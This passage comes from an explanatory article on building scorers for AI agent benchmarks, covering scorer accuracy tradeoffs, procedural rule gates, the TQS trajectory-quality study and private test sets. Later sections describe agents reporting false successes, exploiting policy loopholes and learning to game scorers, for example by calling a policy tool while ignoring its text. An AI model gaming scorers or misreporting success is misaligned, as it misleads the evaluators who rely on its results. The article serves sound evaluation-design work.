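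Known good runs matter just as much. Anthropic suggests a reference solution for each task, meaning a working output that passes every scorer. It also says that when frontier models fail all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. On CORE-Bench, the narrow range of accepted numerical answers was only one of several problems. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to the scoring and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, so we can't say how much of the rise came from the scoring fixes.

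*Benchmark Factory* (2026) checks whether a benchmark ranks models in an order that is supposedly already known. On one set of 40 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 76%, Opus 4.7 passed 62%, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each passed 54%, as expected. The check can catch gross faults, as in an earlier round when Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. But a newer model isn't better at everything, so a builder who deletes every task that breaks the expected order may hide the newer model's real weaknesses. *Benchmark Factory* therefore applies the order only to overall pass rates and removes individual tasks only for defects.

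### Two scorers with the same accuracy

Agreement with human labels can hide a large difference between scorers. Imagine that people label 200 runs, 150 good and 50 bad:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs failed | 15 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
| Bad runs passed | 1 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Agreement with people | 92% | 92% |

For an agent that handles 80% of requests correctly, scorer A would give a pass rate of about 72% and scorer B about 85%. A team deciding whether to release the agent should probably prefer A, because B passes 30% of the bad runs. Someone who wants to study failures should prefer B, because only about 4% of the runs it fails would be good ones, compared with 29% for A. The labelled sample has to include passing runs, since reviewers who read only failures can never find a bad run that the scorer passed.

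Before freezing the scorer, the team should also decide how to count runs that the scorer can't grade. In AG2, a scorer that crashes on a run, for example because there is no final answer, records no score. The pass rate then excludes that run and comes out too high, just as it does when the logs of failed runs are lost. A scorer that returns "fail" for a missing answer avoids this.

### How strict to be about steps

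Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, but its own example for a refund agent requires three calls: to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most 100 dollars, and send a confirmation. The two don't really conflict, because a shop has reasons to insist on an identity check that don't apply to the order in which an agent opens files. alokrm draws a similar line in *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, requiring the agent to have evidence that a cancellation is allowed before making it, but not to get that evidence in a particular way.

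There is good evidence that result checks miss broken rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect τ²-bench score and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). But the rules were not equally important. One forbids sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and the model broke it in 128 of 140 runs. A scorer that failed a run for any violation would fail nearly every run, and its scores would not distinguish the runs in which the agent skipped a required confirmation.

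It makes sense to let a few rules decide the verdict and only count breaches of the others. Cao and colleagues use gates for the serious rules, so that good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a breach. They also mention problems that no gate on a single run will catch. For instance, an agent may demand extra verification from some groups of customers, which someone can see only by comparing many runs.

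*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes corrupt successes, like the refund run with the late policy check, from false successes, in which the agent reports success when the task isn't done. A rule about steps can detect a corrupt success, but detecting a false one requires comparing the agent's reply with the final state.

A strict scorer can also fail a good solution. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, though it may not be better for the airline. Whether the solution should pass depends on whose interests the evaluation is meant to support a claim about, so a general preference for scoring outcomes or steps can't settle the case.

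### Detail, comparability and cost

Lists of differing database fields are useful for debugging, but nobody can rank ten agents by them. Steunebrink argues that a benchmark should produce diagnostic outputs as well as a mean. But if a benchmark reports five columns of results, each vendor can advertise the column it wins. A team can avoid this by choosing one main measure before the runs and reporting the diagnostic checks beside it.

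Which requests a scorer can check depends on the data it needs. The final-state check needs an expected database, which exists only for test requests. The eligibility check takes more work to write, but it can also run on live refunds because it calculates the right amount itself. For this reason, AG2 recommends writing scorers that don't need reference answers where possible.

Small test sets take less work to build and are still useful at first. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks per version, a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 70% is about twice its standard error, so smaller improvements would be hard to tell from chance.

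Some questions, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, require a scorer that understands language. Anthropic recommends deterministic scorers where possible, model judges where necessary, and people mainly to check the judges. It also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and giving judges an "Unknown" option for cases with too little information. AG2 lets developers hide the reference answer from a judge that assesses whether a reply is based on the tool results. A judge that sees the reference may reward a reply for matching it even if the agent only guessed. A judge's high score for politeness shouldn't cancel a failed check on the amount.

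### Choosing the parts of a trajectory-quality score

Sometimes a team wants to score how well an agent worked but has no rule that defines good work, only a number of weak signals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, faced this problem when choosing runs to train coding agents on. All the candidate runs had passed their tests, but some were orderly and others full of repeated commands. Their trajectory-quality score, TQS, is a deterministic weighted average of seven measures:

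| What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tool output becomes more uniform than at the start | 0.30 |
| Actions match the intentions the agent has just stated | 0.25 |
| The agent touches fewer files as the second half goes on | 0.10 |
| It moves between different kinds of action | 0.10 |
| It changes its action or files after an error | 0.10 |
| It avoids stopping early, making no edit, or repeating commands and errors | 0.10 |
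| Its first successful edit comes 20% to 50% of the way through | 0.05 |

To select these measures, Li and colleagues paired passing runs with failing runs of the same task. A measure had to give the passing run the higher score in more than half of the pairs. Its rank correlation with run length also had to be below 0.25 in absolute value, since a measure that mostly reflects length adds little to a count of steps. They excluded one measure of consistency between thoughts, actions and results because its correlation with length was 0.729.

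Another candidate rewarded exploring first and editing later. It met both conditions, but when they included it, 99.9% of the top-ranked runs had the same pattern, so they added a requirement that the selected runs be varied.

Each of the seven measures favoured the passing run in 54% to 64% of pairs when used alone, and the seven combined did so in 73.2%. Pairing runs of the same task is a good idea for other agents too. In the earlier example, it would have removed the false link between rereading the refund policy and failure.

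Li and colleagues then trained the same model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Highest marks from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

The gain over random selection is 14 of 500 tasks, roughly one standard error if we treat the two results as independent, and each model was trained only once. The 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest TQS is better evidence that the score measures something useful.

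Five software-engineering students mostly agreed with the TQS ranking. They compared 900 pairs of passing runs, seeing each pair in both orders. Their verdict changed with the order in 176 pairs. In the other 724, they preferred the run with the higher TQS 78.7% of the time. If we count the changed verdicts as failures to agree, the agreement rate drops to 63%.

Two further results are weaker than they look. The share of runs that passed their tests rose from 54.1% in the lowest tenth by TQS to 86.9% in the highest, but Li and colleagues had chosen the measures partly for their link with passing, using runs from the same collection. More than half of the lowest tenth also passed, so a low TQS is no reason to fail a run. Li and colleagues also report that TQS perfectly separates the top group from the bottom group among runs of similar length, but this was guaranteed because TQS defined the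 groups.

Scoring all 258,134 runs with TQS would take about 49 minutes and cost 10 to 20 cents, compared with about 18,600 dollars for the GPT-4o judge. TQS is so cheap because it ignores what the code means. In one pair of runs, the agent with the lower TQS traced a crash in the Python tool mypy to a missing flag and fixed it in one line, while the agent with the higher TQS duplicated some code and did not fix the timing problem that caused the crash. Claude Sonnet 5 read both runs and preferred the one with the lower TQS.

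### Agents that learn to satisfy the scorer

Once a team uses a score to train or select agents, a high score becomes weaker evidence of good work, even if no agent cheats. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its agent on 100 tasks, and all of them have a true pass rate of 70%. The highest-scoring version will get about 78% or 79% by luck. Testing that version on fresh tasks removes this error.

Training creates a bigger problem, because the agent can learn whatever the scorer rewards. Under the rule "policy before payment", it may learn to call the policy tool and ignore the text it returns. Under the tool-error flag, it may learn to avoid the refund tool. Anthropic describes METR tasks whose instructions told agents to reach a stated threshold, but whose scorer required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them, so training on that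 scorer would have taught models to ignore instructions.

Varying the conditions can let a final-state check show something about an agent's process without inspecting the steps. If the policy's fee, deadline and covered products differ from task to task, an agent can't keep getting the amount right without using the policy. CAISI recommends closing loopholes, stating clearly in the task what the agent may do, and reviewing transcripts for cheating with the help of AI tools.

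Evaluators can also keep the tasks private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an evaluation programme with test data that developers cannot access. Artificial Analysis bases 60% of its current Intelligence Index on private tests or tests with withheld answers, according to PyTorchKR. Secrecy makes it harder to train on the answers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks, which reviewers have often found in public benchmarks. The Hugging Face guide proposes hiding the tasks while publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the design.

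An agent that passes 92% of the public tasks and 78% of the private ones may have learned the public set, or the private tasks may be harder. Testing an older agent that never trained on either set can help show which. If it passes about 70% of both, the sets are probably equally hard for agents like it, and something other than difficulty probably explains most of the 14-point gap. The team can also test the older agent when replacing old tasks with new ones. If the agent's pass rate falls from 70% to 64%, the new tasks are probably harder, and other agents' scores will probably fall too.
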